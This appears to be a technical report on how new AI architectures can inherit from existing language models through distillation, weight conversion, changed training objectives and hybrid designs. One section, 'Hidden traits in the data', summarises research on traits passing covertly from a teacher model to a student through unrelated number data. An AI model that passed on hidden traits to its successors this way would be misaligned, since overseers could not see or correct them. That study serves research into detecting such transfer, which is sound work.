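Distillation is one reason why reaching a given level of capability takes less compute the second time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, distinguishes two rates of progress. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the best available level.

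One study of catch-up scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough for each score. That amount fell 16-fold per year at the median, and about 60-fold by a weighted average. The study's forecast, which also took other evidence into account, was a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Under that interval, if a level of capability first took 10²⁶ FLOP, a follower a year later would need between 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

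Even that wide range may be too narrow. The rates for individual scores ran from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, some of them based on only two or three models. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result depended on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold, with the median unchanged at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Both agreed that an older figure of 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up. Ho, who reviewed many such estimates for Epoch AI, guesses that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by about 10-fold a year, with an 80%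 interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

The analysis deliberately includes distilled models, without counting the teacher's training, on the grounds that existing models will in practice help to train later ones. This approach makes sense for a successor too, but the resulting estimate combines the effects of distillation with those of better algorithms, better data and training for reasoning. It therefore can't tell us how much a new paradigm would save through distillation alone. Nearly all the models it covers are also transformers, which their developers had years of practice at training.

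Distillation may have a clearer effect on the cost of running models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that it is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen by about 3-fold a year. As the biggest models get better, so do the small ones distilled from them. A successor trained on the outputs of the biggest models would therefore have to compete with cheap language models distilled from those same models.

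### How a student can pass its teacher

A student can outperform its teacher, although perfect imitation would only make them equal. Busbridge and colleagues found that some students predicted text better than their teachers did, and the image transformer beat its weakest convolutional teacher by 2.7 percentage points. This can happen in several ways.

The simplest way to counter the teacher's errors is to train the student on the true answers as well, as in the first term of the loss. The image transformer was trained this way, so it could learn from the labels where its teacher was wrong.

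A successor could also learn from several teachers whose mistakes differ. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that were identical except for their random starting weights. Each identified about 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and the average of their predictions was right 61.1% of the time. A single student of the same size, distilled from that average, reached 60.8%. A successor could combine language models from competing companies this way, although models trained on much the same web text probably share many of their mistakes.

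Developers can also check the teacher's work and keep only what passes. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of programming problem in 30% of attempts. Ten attempts then have a 97% chance of including at least one correct solution, which a grader can pick out. The student trains only on these solutions, which are far more reliable than the teacher's typical answer. The teacher can also use search, exploring many possible steps before choosing one, and the student learns to produce the result directly. AlphaZero improved this way without an outside teacher, by training its network to imitate the moves chosen by a search that the same network had guided.

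Checking works best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can recognise a right answer. For a legal judgement or an obscure historical fact, often no such check exists, and the student is likely to copy the teacher's mistakes. If the option to which the teacher gives 0.7 in the three-option example is wrong, a student that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always picks the most likely option will be wrong every time. Inconsistent mistakes do less harm, because they partly cancel out over many examples.

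Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student model inherits its teacher's biases even if the text it trains on has none. Datology AI sees a related risk in training text that models generate without source documents, which can contain invented facts and have gaps on subjects the model covers poorly. Rewriting real documents limits both problems because the content comes from outside the model.

### Hidden traits in the data

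Developers can check a teacher's output for false statements and obvious biases, but some traits may pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a language model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. Then they asked the copy about its favourite animal.

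The copy mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The effect was fragile. The rate dropped to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard instruction that preceded every training example. The effect also depended on LoRA, a shortcut in which developers freeze a model and train a small set of extra weights. It was strongest with a medium number of extra weights and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

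*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) is a reason not to dismiss the effect. Its measure of the hidden trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 training examples to 8.5 with 60,000, and real distillation typically uses far more than 10,000. Earlier work had traced the signal to tokens where the teacher's output differs from what the untrained student would have written. Leaving out the first of these tokens in every example weakened the trait, but the measure still rose to 7.1.

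A successor with a different architecture is probably less exposed. Nief and colleagues think training changes the student's extra weights to reproduce the teacher's slight preferences for certain digits, and in this network the same change happens to favour wolves. Those digits should have no link to wolves in a network with entirely different weights. If this explanation is right, training a new design from scratch on the incumbent's text would pass on the errors and opinions that readers can see in the text, but few of the hidden ones. A successor that starts from the incumbent's own weights would be less protected.

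## Converting a trained model into a different architecture

A new model trained on an old one's outputs has to relearn what the old one learned. Weight conversion avoids much of this by starting the new model from the old weights. Researchers have mostly used it to replace a transformer's attention layers with state-space layers or closely related ones. They have converted models with up to 72 billion weights, in one case for less than $2,000.

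### What the two designs share

A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Changing how the model uses context requires replacing only the attention. In Qwen3-8B, an openly available model from Alibaba, attention accounts for about 1.5 billion of roughly 8 billion weights. A developer can copy nearly everything else, including the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back.

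The copied parts may also hold most of the model's knowledge. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) based one of the cheapest conversion methods on this theory, and they trained the copied feed-forward networks gently to avoid overwriting them. They did not test the theory separately, but their converted models keep most of the original models' scores on a broad test of knowledge.

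Even the part that changes has a lot in common with its replacement. Attention multiplies each token's internal representation x by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

The value holds the information that later positions can use. How much of it they receive depends on how well their queries match the key. The output at position t is a weighted average of all the values so far,

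yₜ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

in which each value's share is

aᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / (exp(qₜ·k₁) + … + exp(qₜ·kₜ))

Each new query changes all the attention weights, so the model has to store every key and value separately, and attention's memory use grows with the length of the text.

Without the exponential and the division, the shares are simply qₜ·kᵢ, and the formula can be rearranged:

yₜ = (qₜ·k₁)v₁ + … + (qₜ·kₜ)vₜ = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ) qₜ

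Here vkᵀ is a table of every number in v multiplied by every number in k. The query now stands outside the bracket, so the model can add up the bracket as it goes along and discard the separate keys and values. If each key and value has 128 numbers, the sum is always a table of 128 × 128 numbers, however long the text becomes. Researchers call this linear attention, and it is the simplest case of the general state update

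Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + vₜBₜ,  yₜ = Sₜqₜ

S is the state, A controls how much of the old state survives, and B controls how the new value is added. The formula omits a term that passes the current value straight to the output. Linear attention keeps the old state unchanged and sets B to kᵀ, where k is the current key. In Mamba-2, A is the factor α that makes older information fade. Gated DeltaNet erases whatever the state already holds under the current key before adding the new value.

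All these layers use queries, keys and values, so a developer can initialize the new layer with the old W_Q, W_K and W_V. These matrices already extract useful information from the text, although the new layer will combine it differently.

The new layer can't do everything the old one did, because all the values now share one table. Reading the state with the key k₁ returns v₁ cleanly only if the other keys are perpendicular to k₁, and at most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can be mutually perpendicular. With more keys than that, the stored values start to blend.

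*Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) expresses the limit more generally, using a theorem from control theory. For any particular text, a state-space layer can reproduce an attention layer exactly if its state is large enough. Any cut in the text defines a table of the shares of attention that positions after the cut give to tokens before it. The rank of this table is the number of independent pieces of information that have to cross the cut, and the state needs as many dimensions as the highest rank at any cut. This number can be small for a layer that mostly uses nearby words, but in the worst case it is as large as the number of tokens in the text.

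### How Priming works

In May 2026, Chattopadhyay and colleagues at Amazon published Priming, a conversion method based on this result. It keeps the attention layers that would need a large state and replaces the others. They applied it to the 8-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen3, replacing half of the attention layers in each.

Calculating the rank directly would be impractical, so they chose the layers by experiment. They limited one attention layer at a time to the latest 2,048 tokens and measured how far the model's scores on long documents fell. If the scores hardly fell, the layer must be doing mostly local work. The layers that mattered most were in the middle of the 8B model (numbers 13 to 21 of 36) and later in the 32B model (38 to 52 of 64), so no fixed pattern would have matched both. In texts of 128,000 tokens, models that kept every other attention layer reached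 52% of the transformer's score, while models that kept the most important ones reached 82%.

Priming then copies the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention layer into the layer that replaces it. The new layer also has a gate that adjusts its output, which has no counterpart in attention. Priming builds the gate's starting weights from the old value and output matrices. The parts that control fading start with random values.

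Modern transformers save memory by letting several queries share one key and value, which causes a problem when they are converted. Sharing does little harm in the original model because it stores every token, so each query can still retrieve the relevant information. But a compressed state can't recover information that the model never wrote into it, so sharing reduces what the state can hold. Priming adds a small set of weights, less than 1% of the total in the 32B model, that lets the shared keys and values diverge during training.

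To align the new layers with the old, the developers then run the original and converted models on the same 40 billion tokens, mostly web text, and train only the new layers until the two models' final internal signals match as closely as possible. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried matching the signals at every layer, but this worked less well. Apparently it helps to let the intermediate signals differ from the original model's.

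Finally, they train the whole converted model to predict the next token, using data suited to its intended job. For the reasoning models, they use 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, 10 to 25 billion tokens of longer material, and 3 billion tokens to make the answer format consistent.

Alibaba pretrained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say their converted 8B models needed fewer than 150 billion, about 0.4% as many. (The amounts they list for each stage of the 8B reasoning model add up to 168 billion, which is still under 0.5%.) At 6 FLOP per weight per token, pretraining took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the conversion about 7 × 10²¹.

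The 40 billion tokens of alignment are the only part of the smaller figure that is specific to conversion, and they come to about 0.1% of the original pretraining. The last stage accounts for most of the figure, but it would also improve an ordinary transformer.

### Where the improvement came from

The converted 32B model beat the model it came from. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also gave the unconverted transformer the same post-training, so readers can separate the effect of the new layers from that of the extra training.

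| Model | Average on eight reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B as Alibaba released it | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-32B after Amazon's post-training | 64.1 |
| Converted model after Amazon's post-training | 63.0 |

The converted model gained 3.8 points over the released one, but the transformer gained 4.9 from the same data. The post-training therefore explains the improvement, and the new layers lowered the score by 1.1 points, or 1.7% relative to the transformer. That difference is not far above the noise, since the standard error of the averages is around 0.5 points. One of the larger drops, from 69.3 to 66.3, was on a test of calling software tools. In a separate comparison, converted models for general instructions lost more on long documents, where the 32B versions scored within about 5% of the transformer.

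The benefit of the new layers is efficiency. With half of the attention layers gone, the store of keys and values is half the size, and the same hardware can handle about twice as many texts at once. If a developer replaces a fraction r of the attention layers, output speed on long texts should rise by a factor of roughly

1 / (1 − r)

which is 2 when r is one half. The 8B model produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per second as the original on texts of 128,000 tokens. The 32B versions reached 2.1 times, because a larger share of their time goes on the feed-forward networks, which the conversion leaves alone. On texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens, a converted model can be slower than the original.

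The state-space layers help the model handle long documents as well as saving memory. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built another version of the 8B model in which the replaced layers kept ordinary attention but could see only the latest 512 tokens. It used two to four times as much memory per replaced layer as the state-space versions and still scored at least 5% lower on long documents, so a compressed summary of the whole text was more useful than exact access to the most recent part.

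Converting a trained model into a new architecture produces a capable model with very little compute, but developers have to keep training it to outperform models built on the old architecture.

### Cheaper conversions

Other groups have converted models with far less training than Amazon used. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier methods that needed between 7 billion and 400 billion tokens to turn a transformer into a hybrid. Its own method, HALO, needs 2.3 billion. HALO builds on RADLADS, which uses 350 to 700 million tokens and removes attention altogether.

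RADLADS first trains each new layer on 100 million tokens to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces. It then trains the complete model to match the original's token probabilities, and finally trains it on longer texts to improve its use of context. For the model with 72 billion weights, the first two steps took about 60 hours on one machine with eight chips. HALO is similar but keeps a quarter of the attention layers. It keeps the ones whose replacement most harms the model's ability to retrieve facts from the text and least harms its performance on common-sense questions.

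Apple researchers took a different route to Mamba-2, with linear attention as a halfway point. The trouble with dropping the exponential from the attention formula is that it also removes attention's ability to focus sharply on a few tokens. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, train a small network φ so that

exp(q·k) ≈ φ(q)·φ(k)

This keeps some of the sharpness and still allows the rearrangement that replaces a growing store with a running sum. The method uses 1 billion tokens to learn φ. It then copies the result into a Mamba-2 layer, with the layer's extra parts initially set to have no effect, and trains the model on 9 billion more tokens.

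| Method | Models converted | Attention layers kept | Training tokens | Share of original pretraining | Converted model against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion weights | Half | About 150 billion | 0.4% | 63.0 against 64.1 on reasoning, with equal post-training |
| HALO | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion weights | A quarter | 2.3 billion | Under 0.01% | 55.9 against 58.5 on common sense |
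| RADLADS | Qwen2.5, 7 to 72 billion weights | None | 350–700 million | Under 0.005% | 92% of the original's margin over chance on a knowledge test |
| Apple's two steps | Pythia, 1 billion weights | None | 10 billion | 3% | Perplexity of 14.01 against 13.86 |

The results in the last column are on different scales. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 14 equally likely tokens. The RADLADS figure is the converted model's margin over random guessing, as a percentage of the original model's margin. If random guessing scores 25% and the original model scores 75%, a converted model with 92% of that margin scores about 71%.

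A conversion can also use too few training tokens. Goldstein and colleagues cite an earlier method that used only 40 million, and its fully converted model did worse than random guessing on the same knowledge test. They blame the method's simple version of linear attention and its use of the LoRA shortcut. They also found that training for longer did not always help.

The table makes the methods look closer in quality than they are. Chen and colleagues converted the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights into two versions, one that kept a quarter of its attention layers and one that kept none. They then hid a "needle", a small piece of information, in texts of various lengths.

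| Version | Common-sense score | Needles found in 8,000 tokens | In 32,000 tokens | In 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 38.6% |
| A quarter of attention kept | 55.9 | 94.9% | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| No attention kept | 56.0 | 64.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The two converted versions do equally well on common sense, but the version without attention is useless at finding something in a long text. (The original does badly at 128,000 tokens because Alibaba designed it for shorter texts, while Chen and colleagues gave their version a different way of tracking positions.) Apple's model has the same weakness. It nearly matches its original's perplexity, but it scores 32.7% against 42.1% on a test where the missing word has usually appeared earlier in the passage.

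One would expect this from the algebra, since general knowledge sits largely in the parts the developer copied, while the part that changed retrieves information from the text.

### When the converted model has to write

Many published conversion results come from likelihood scoring, in which a test program supplies several possible answers and checks whether the model gives the right one the highest probability. In ordinary use, the model has to produce the answer itself. *When Perplexity Lies* (Kostelec, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares testing with and without supplied answers on QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights that is apparently one of those Goldstein and colleagues released.

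| Test | Original, likelihood | Converted, likelihood | Original, written answers | Converted, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, easy | 81.5 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 |
| Science questions, hard | 55.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| Completing a passage | 80.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 57.5 |

On average, the converted model trailed the original by 0.2 points with likelihood scoring and by 20.8 points when it had to write the answers. The gap was larger on tasks that need several steps. The original solved 90.2% of school mathematics problems and the converted model 17.4%. On short programming tasks, the score fell from 85.4% to 31.7%.

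One reason is that errors build up when a model writes its own answer, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. If every token had a 1% chance of sending the answer off course (an invented figure), only 37% of 100-token answers would avoid it. With likelihood scoring, the test program supplies the whole answer, so the model's own mistakes never enter the context.

The converted model may also have lost some of its training as an assistant. Goldstein and colleagues used web text for the conversion, and Chen and colleagues warn that such text can weaken the instruction-following that developers add in post-training. The 7B model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 71.4 to 46.6. The model may therefore still contain the information for some answers that it no longer gives in the required form.

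Kostelec and colleagues looked for a remedy in experiments with a much smaller Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights. Their method, GenDistill, uses about 800 million tokens and keeps 7 of 28 attention layers. Several choices made a large difference:

- Conversations that a Qwen3 model had written, and whose answers someone had checked, made the best training data. The average score ranged from 26.2% to 46.9% across six datasets.
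- Learning from the original's token probabilities worked much better than learning from the text alone. With 500 million tokens, it raised the programming score from 1.2% to 21.9%.
- Training only on the answers and ignoring the questions raised the mathematics score from 17.6% to 39.8% at the same budget.
- Freezing the remaining attention layers added 5.2 points on average to the scores for written answers. With likelihood scoring the gain was 0.4 points, so a developer who relied on that would have missed it.

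The best model kept 86–90% of the original's score on knowledge tests, but only 60% on school mathematics, 58% on long documents and 56% on programming. Kostelec and colleagues think closing the gap would take more data, reinforcement learning, or training in which the model learns from its own attempts. They caution that the best settings may differ for larger models.

More thorough repairs need far more training. MiniCPM-SALA, a project that Kostelec and colleagues mention, used a trillion tokens. Priming looks more efficient with 150 billion, since its reasoning benchmarks require written answers and its 32B model came within 1.7% of the transformer. But Priming also kept half of the attention layers, and nobody has tested how much of its success came from that rather than from the longer training.

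The number of tokens a converted model needs to match the original therefore depends heavily on the measure. A few hundred million can be enough to match it on likelihood scores. The best current evidence suggests that a converted model needs over a hundred billion to write, reason and look things up about as well as the original, with a good part of the old attention still in place.

### Changing the training objective

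A developer can also keep the layers and change what the model trains to do. For example, simple changes to the architecture can turn an autoregressive transformer into a diffusion language model. In the autoregressive model's attention formula, the average stops at position t so that the model can't see the tokens it has to predict. A diffusion model also needs the text to the right, so the developer extends the average to the end of the text and adds an entry for the mask to the token table. All the old weights still fit, and training on masked text teaches the model to use them for the new task.

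Gong and colleagues converted pretrained transformers into diffusion models in DiffuLLaMA, and Ye and colleagues did the same in Dream. *DreamingGoose* (Boesch, Wee and Stranzl, 2026) reports that these projects showed that pretrained transformers can still work after conversion, and that converting one takes far less compute than training a diffusion model from scratch.

Changing the input is harder. Some researchers want models to read bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. The old token table, which has a learned entry for each of many thousands of tokens, is of little use to such a model because a byte has only 256 possible values. The middle layers have also adapted to units about the size of a word, while a byte usually holds one letter. One solution is to add small new layers that group bytes into larger chunks before the old layers and split the chunks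 back into bytes afterwards. The developer can then keep the middle of the network and train mostly the new layers at either end.

Boesch and colleagues changed both the layers and the training objective of a trained model, a combination they believe nobody had tried before. They worked in stages to see at which stage each ability disappeared. They started from Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights and replaced every attention layer with a version of Gated DeltaNet. These layers process text only from left to right, so the next stage paired each one with a layer that processes it from right to left. The last stage trained the model to restore masked tokens.

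In the retrieval test, the models had to give the partner of one token from a list of token pairs. The original transformers answered correctly in 34–58% of cases, depending on the model and the length of the list. Both converted models scored zero after their attention was replaced. Diffusion training came after this loss, so it can't have caused it, but it didn't restore the ability either.

This is an unreviewed preprint, and the first stage used only about 30 million tokens, less than a tenth of what RADLADS needs. Most of those tokens were repeats of a small sample of Wikipedia. The new layers also started from random numbers instead of the old attention matrices. The converted 8B model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's 78% of the time on text from the training sample, but 54% of the time on unseen text from the same source. Chen and colleagues' model without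 attention, which had far more training, still found 64% of the needles in 8,000-token texts, so a more careful conversion would probably have preserved some of the retrieval ability.

The new layers could do the task. Boesch and colleagues had trained the same kind of layer from scratch on an artificial version with 16 pairs, and it answered 99.6% of questions correctly. They therefore added retrieval exercises to the diffusion stage, with more and more text between the list and the question. When they lengthened the gap on a fixed schedule, only one of three runs with the smaller model learned to retrieve, and only partly. When they lengthened it only while the model was getting at least 60% right, all three runs reached about 97%. With the 8B model, two of three runs succeeded.

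Even these models failed completely on tokens that had never appeared in the exercises, while the transformers could answer questions about the same tokens without any such exercises. So the converted models relearned the skill only for the material they had practised, and did not recover the general ability that the original had learned from ordinary text.

### Where conversion stops

Moudgil and colleagues' results suggest that conversion depends heavily on how well the new model's structure matches the old one's. When they skipped the stage that trains φ but kept the layer they had designed to accept the old attention weights, perplexity rose only from 14.01 to 15.74. When they distilled the same transformer directly into an ordinary Mamba model, perplexity stayed above 100. The ordinary Mamba was still closely related to the transformer and could read the same tokens and predict the same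 targets, but it had no good place for some of what the transformer had learned.

More distant successors have fewer places where the old weights could fit. A JEPA world model doesn't predict tokens, so it doesn't need a token table or the layer that scores possible next words. A developer could try copying some of the feed-forward networks, but those were trained to process signals that the new model would not produce. A brain-like learner may have nothing that corresponds to an attention matrix or a feed-forward layer.

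This limit also affects which successors researchers are likely to find. Conversion lets them test a new layer in a large model without paying for pretraining. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used it to compare three state-space designs in otherwise identical 8B models, which averaged 48.6, 48.4 and 47.0 on long documents. This comparison would previously have required three full pretraining runs.

But a design can do well in a conversion test because it takes over a transformer's weights well, rather than because it learns well. Goldstein and colleagues found that some components that seem important in pretraining made almost no difference during conversion. Chen and colleagues add that converted hybrids usually perform worse than hybrids trained from scratch. Testing by conversion takes less compute, but it therefore favours designs that resemble the transformer, and a more radical design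 has to be tested in a pretraining run of its own.

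## Systems that combine old and new components

The converted models that came closest to their originals kept some of their attention layers. Several companies now pretrain models at full scale with a mix of old and new layers from the start. In these layer hybrids, the two types of layer alternate inside one network. A modular hybrid is a looser combination, in which a system with its own way of learning uses a language model, or a large piece of one, for a particular job such as understanding instructions. Layer hybrids are already commercial products, while modular hybrids are common mainly in robotics.

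### What each type of layer contributes

Attention contributes exact recall. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports results on four versions of the needle test in texts of 2,000 tokens. On one version, a model with ordinary attention scored 89–99%, depending on the setting. A model that used Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) instead scored 2–79%. KDA is a recurrent layer, so it carries a fixed-size state through the text, as state-space layers and linear attention do.

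Recurrent layers contribute cheap memory. If a fraction a of a model's L layers use attention, its memory use for a text of n tokens is roughly

M = a × L × n × c + (1 − a) × L × s

where c is the storage that one token needs in one attention layer and s is the size of a recurrent layer's state. On long texts the first term dominates, so a model that keeps a quarter of its attention layers needs about a quarter of the memory.

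Recurrent layers can also be better at tracking things that change. For example, a text might list the contents of ten boxes in a row, describe hundreds of swaps in which two boxes trade places, and end with a question about what the third box in the row now contains. Recurrent layers can track which box ends up third, and attention can look up what that box contains. *Chimera* (2026), which describes a hybrid image generator, cites a proof that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, alternating the two types of layer can solve problems that neither type solves alone.

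The combination can still struggle with questions that need a chain of lookups, such as finding Anna's manager in one place and that manager's office in another. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, for this kind of reasoning, a block with a single attention layer needs a capacity that grows at least with the square root of the text's length, and that adding recurrent layers doesn't help. Large models have many attention layers, so the proof doesn't settle what they can do, but at least one company has found a similar weakness in practice.

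### Layer hybrids trained from scratch

The most useful comparison comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) pretrained a hybrid with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of which are active for each token, and compared it with a full-attention model trained by the same recipe.

Their recurrent layer, KDA, is a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. In the general state update Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + vₜBₜ, Gated DeltaNet uses

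A = α(I − βkkᵀ),  B = βkᵀ

Here I is the matrix that leaves the state as it was, β controls how strongly the layer overwrites what it had stored under the key k, and α makes the whole state fade. KDA gives each of the key's d components its own rate of fading:

A = Diag(α₁, …, α_d)(I − βkkᵀ)

A component whose α stays at 0.999 still holds 37% of its content after 1,000 tokens. If α stays at 0.9, only about 0.5% is left after 50 tokens. A single layer can therefore keep some information for a long time while discarding the rest.

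The *Kimi Linear* report gives headline scores of 47.2 for full attention, 47.9 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and 51.0 for the hybrid with KDA. Swapping in an existing recurrent layer added less than a point, and improving that layer added about three more. The paper also reports up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values, about what the formula predicts, and up to six times the output speed at a million tokens. Moonshot was testing its own invention, but others have since adopted KDA.

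One of them is the Russian technology company Yandex, whose *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) combines KDA with full attention. Yandex chose this design after training rival configurations from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. It had built its previous model by further training the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but it started this one from random weights. The new model has about a third as many weights in total, yet it did better than the previous one on most tests. It scored 91.1% against 72.6% on a set of mathematics problems, roughly tied on one test of Russian factual knowledge, and did worse on an English trivia test. Yandex therefore improved most results without inheriting weights, but better data and a dedicated stage of reasoning training probably explain much of the gain, so the comparison provides little evidence about KDA.

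NVIDIA's Nemotron models use even less attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a network made mostly of Mamba-2 layers and feed-forward layers, with attention only in the few places where information has to move freely across the whole text. The models range from 31.6 billion weights (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025) to 550 billion (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

| Model | Total weights | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers to attention layers |
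|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion | KDA | 20 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | KDA | 69 to 24 |
| Qwen3.5 | Several sizes | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion | KDA | 3 to 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 billion | Mamba-2 | 23 to 6 |

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the counts for Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives those for Kimi K3. Three companies have settled on a ratio close to three to one. Alibaba kept Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.8, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026). A variant called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next adds sparse attention, which processes only selected parts of the text.

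It is hard to tell how much of the largest hybrids' performance comes from their new layers. Kimi (2026) claims that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but this figure combines the effect of KDA with those of several other changes to the architecture, training and data. NVIDIA's speed figures have the same problem. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports 2.34 times the output of a Qwen3.5 model of similar size on one kind of agent task, but Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, and storing Nemotron's numbers with four bits instead of sixteen accounts for a 2.43-fold difference in NVIDIA's own tests.

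Nemotron 3.5 Super also has a double inheritance, and it shows that a new hybrid can inherit directly from an existing one. NVIDIA started from the weights of Nemotron 3 Super and trained them for a trillion tokens with the larger Ultra as teacher.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese company, had already tried a large hybrid and given it up. MiniMax-Text-01 alternated full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. M2, its successor, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

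The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at complex reasoning that links several pieces of information. The team built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model. Sun also found the software immature. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding, and MiniMax still had to make it work with two standard ways of saving time: prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when a new request begins with the same text, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

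MiniMax has published no scores for the reasoning failure. The figures in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) come from a different experiment, in which the team limited some of a partly trained M2's attention to a sliding window of recent tokens.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
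| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from a rare language with reference material supplied | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing faults in real software, after further training | 54.7 | 50.2 |

MiniMax continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens in various configurations, but none closed the gap. Sun's explanation is that the parts of the network that retrieve information form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), however, finds that sliding windows can match or beat full attention if the model can learn to attend to nothing when nothing is relevant. Sun had ruled out a related explanation for his own result. Perhaps the timing matters more, since MiniMax added sliding windows to a model that had already been trained without them.

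The software problems have eased since then. Moonshot contributed code for prefix caching with KDA to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Nemotron 3.5 Super supports speculative decoding, and its four-bit version keeps a median of 99.6% of the original accuracy across 36 benchmarks. Evaluation is still difficult. Yandex found that a model's error on text held out from training poorly predicted how designs would rank on useful tasks.

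MiniMax has also moved away from full attention in its newer model, M3, but it uses sparse attention rather than recurrent layers. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. The model keeps every token but reads only some of them. A small scoring network ranks blocks of 128 tokens, and each group of queries attends to the 16 highest-ranked blocks, or 2,048 tokens. At a million tokens, this cuts the computation for attention 28.4-fold. In a test model with 109 billion weights, the results matched those of full attention. Lai and colleagues chose this approach partly because it could reuse existing software and hardware, and it also works on models already trained with full attention. MiniMax therefore got much of the saving expected from recurrent layers while keeping more of its existing technology.

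### Language-model layers inside a JEPA

Modular hybrids reuse old models in systems that learn differently. VL-JEPA, which Chen, Shukor, LeCun and colleagues published in December 2025, applies LeCun's JEPA approach to questions about images and video. Instead of predicting an answer's tokens, as an ordinary vision-language model does, VL-JEPA predicts a vector, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. The vectors for "The dog catches the ball" and "the ball ends up in the dog's mouth" can be close together, even though the sentences share few words in the same places.

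In simplified form, training reduces

loss = −log [exp(ŝ·s/τ) / (exp(ŝ·s₁/τ) + exp(ŝ·s₂/τ) + …)]

where ŝ is the predicted vector, s is the vector of the correct text, s₁, s₂ and so on are the vectors of all the texts in the same training batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when the prediction is much closer to the right text than to the others.

Almost all the parts are second-hand:

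| Part | Origin | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Video encoder | V-JEPA 2, an earlier Meta world model | Froze it |
| Predictor | The last eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model | Trained it, and let every position see the whole input |
| Text encoder | EmbeddingGemma, a Google model that turns text into vectors | Trained it slowly |

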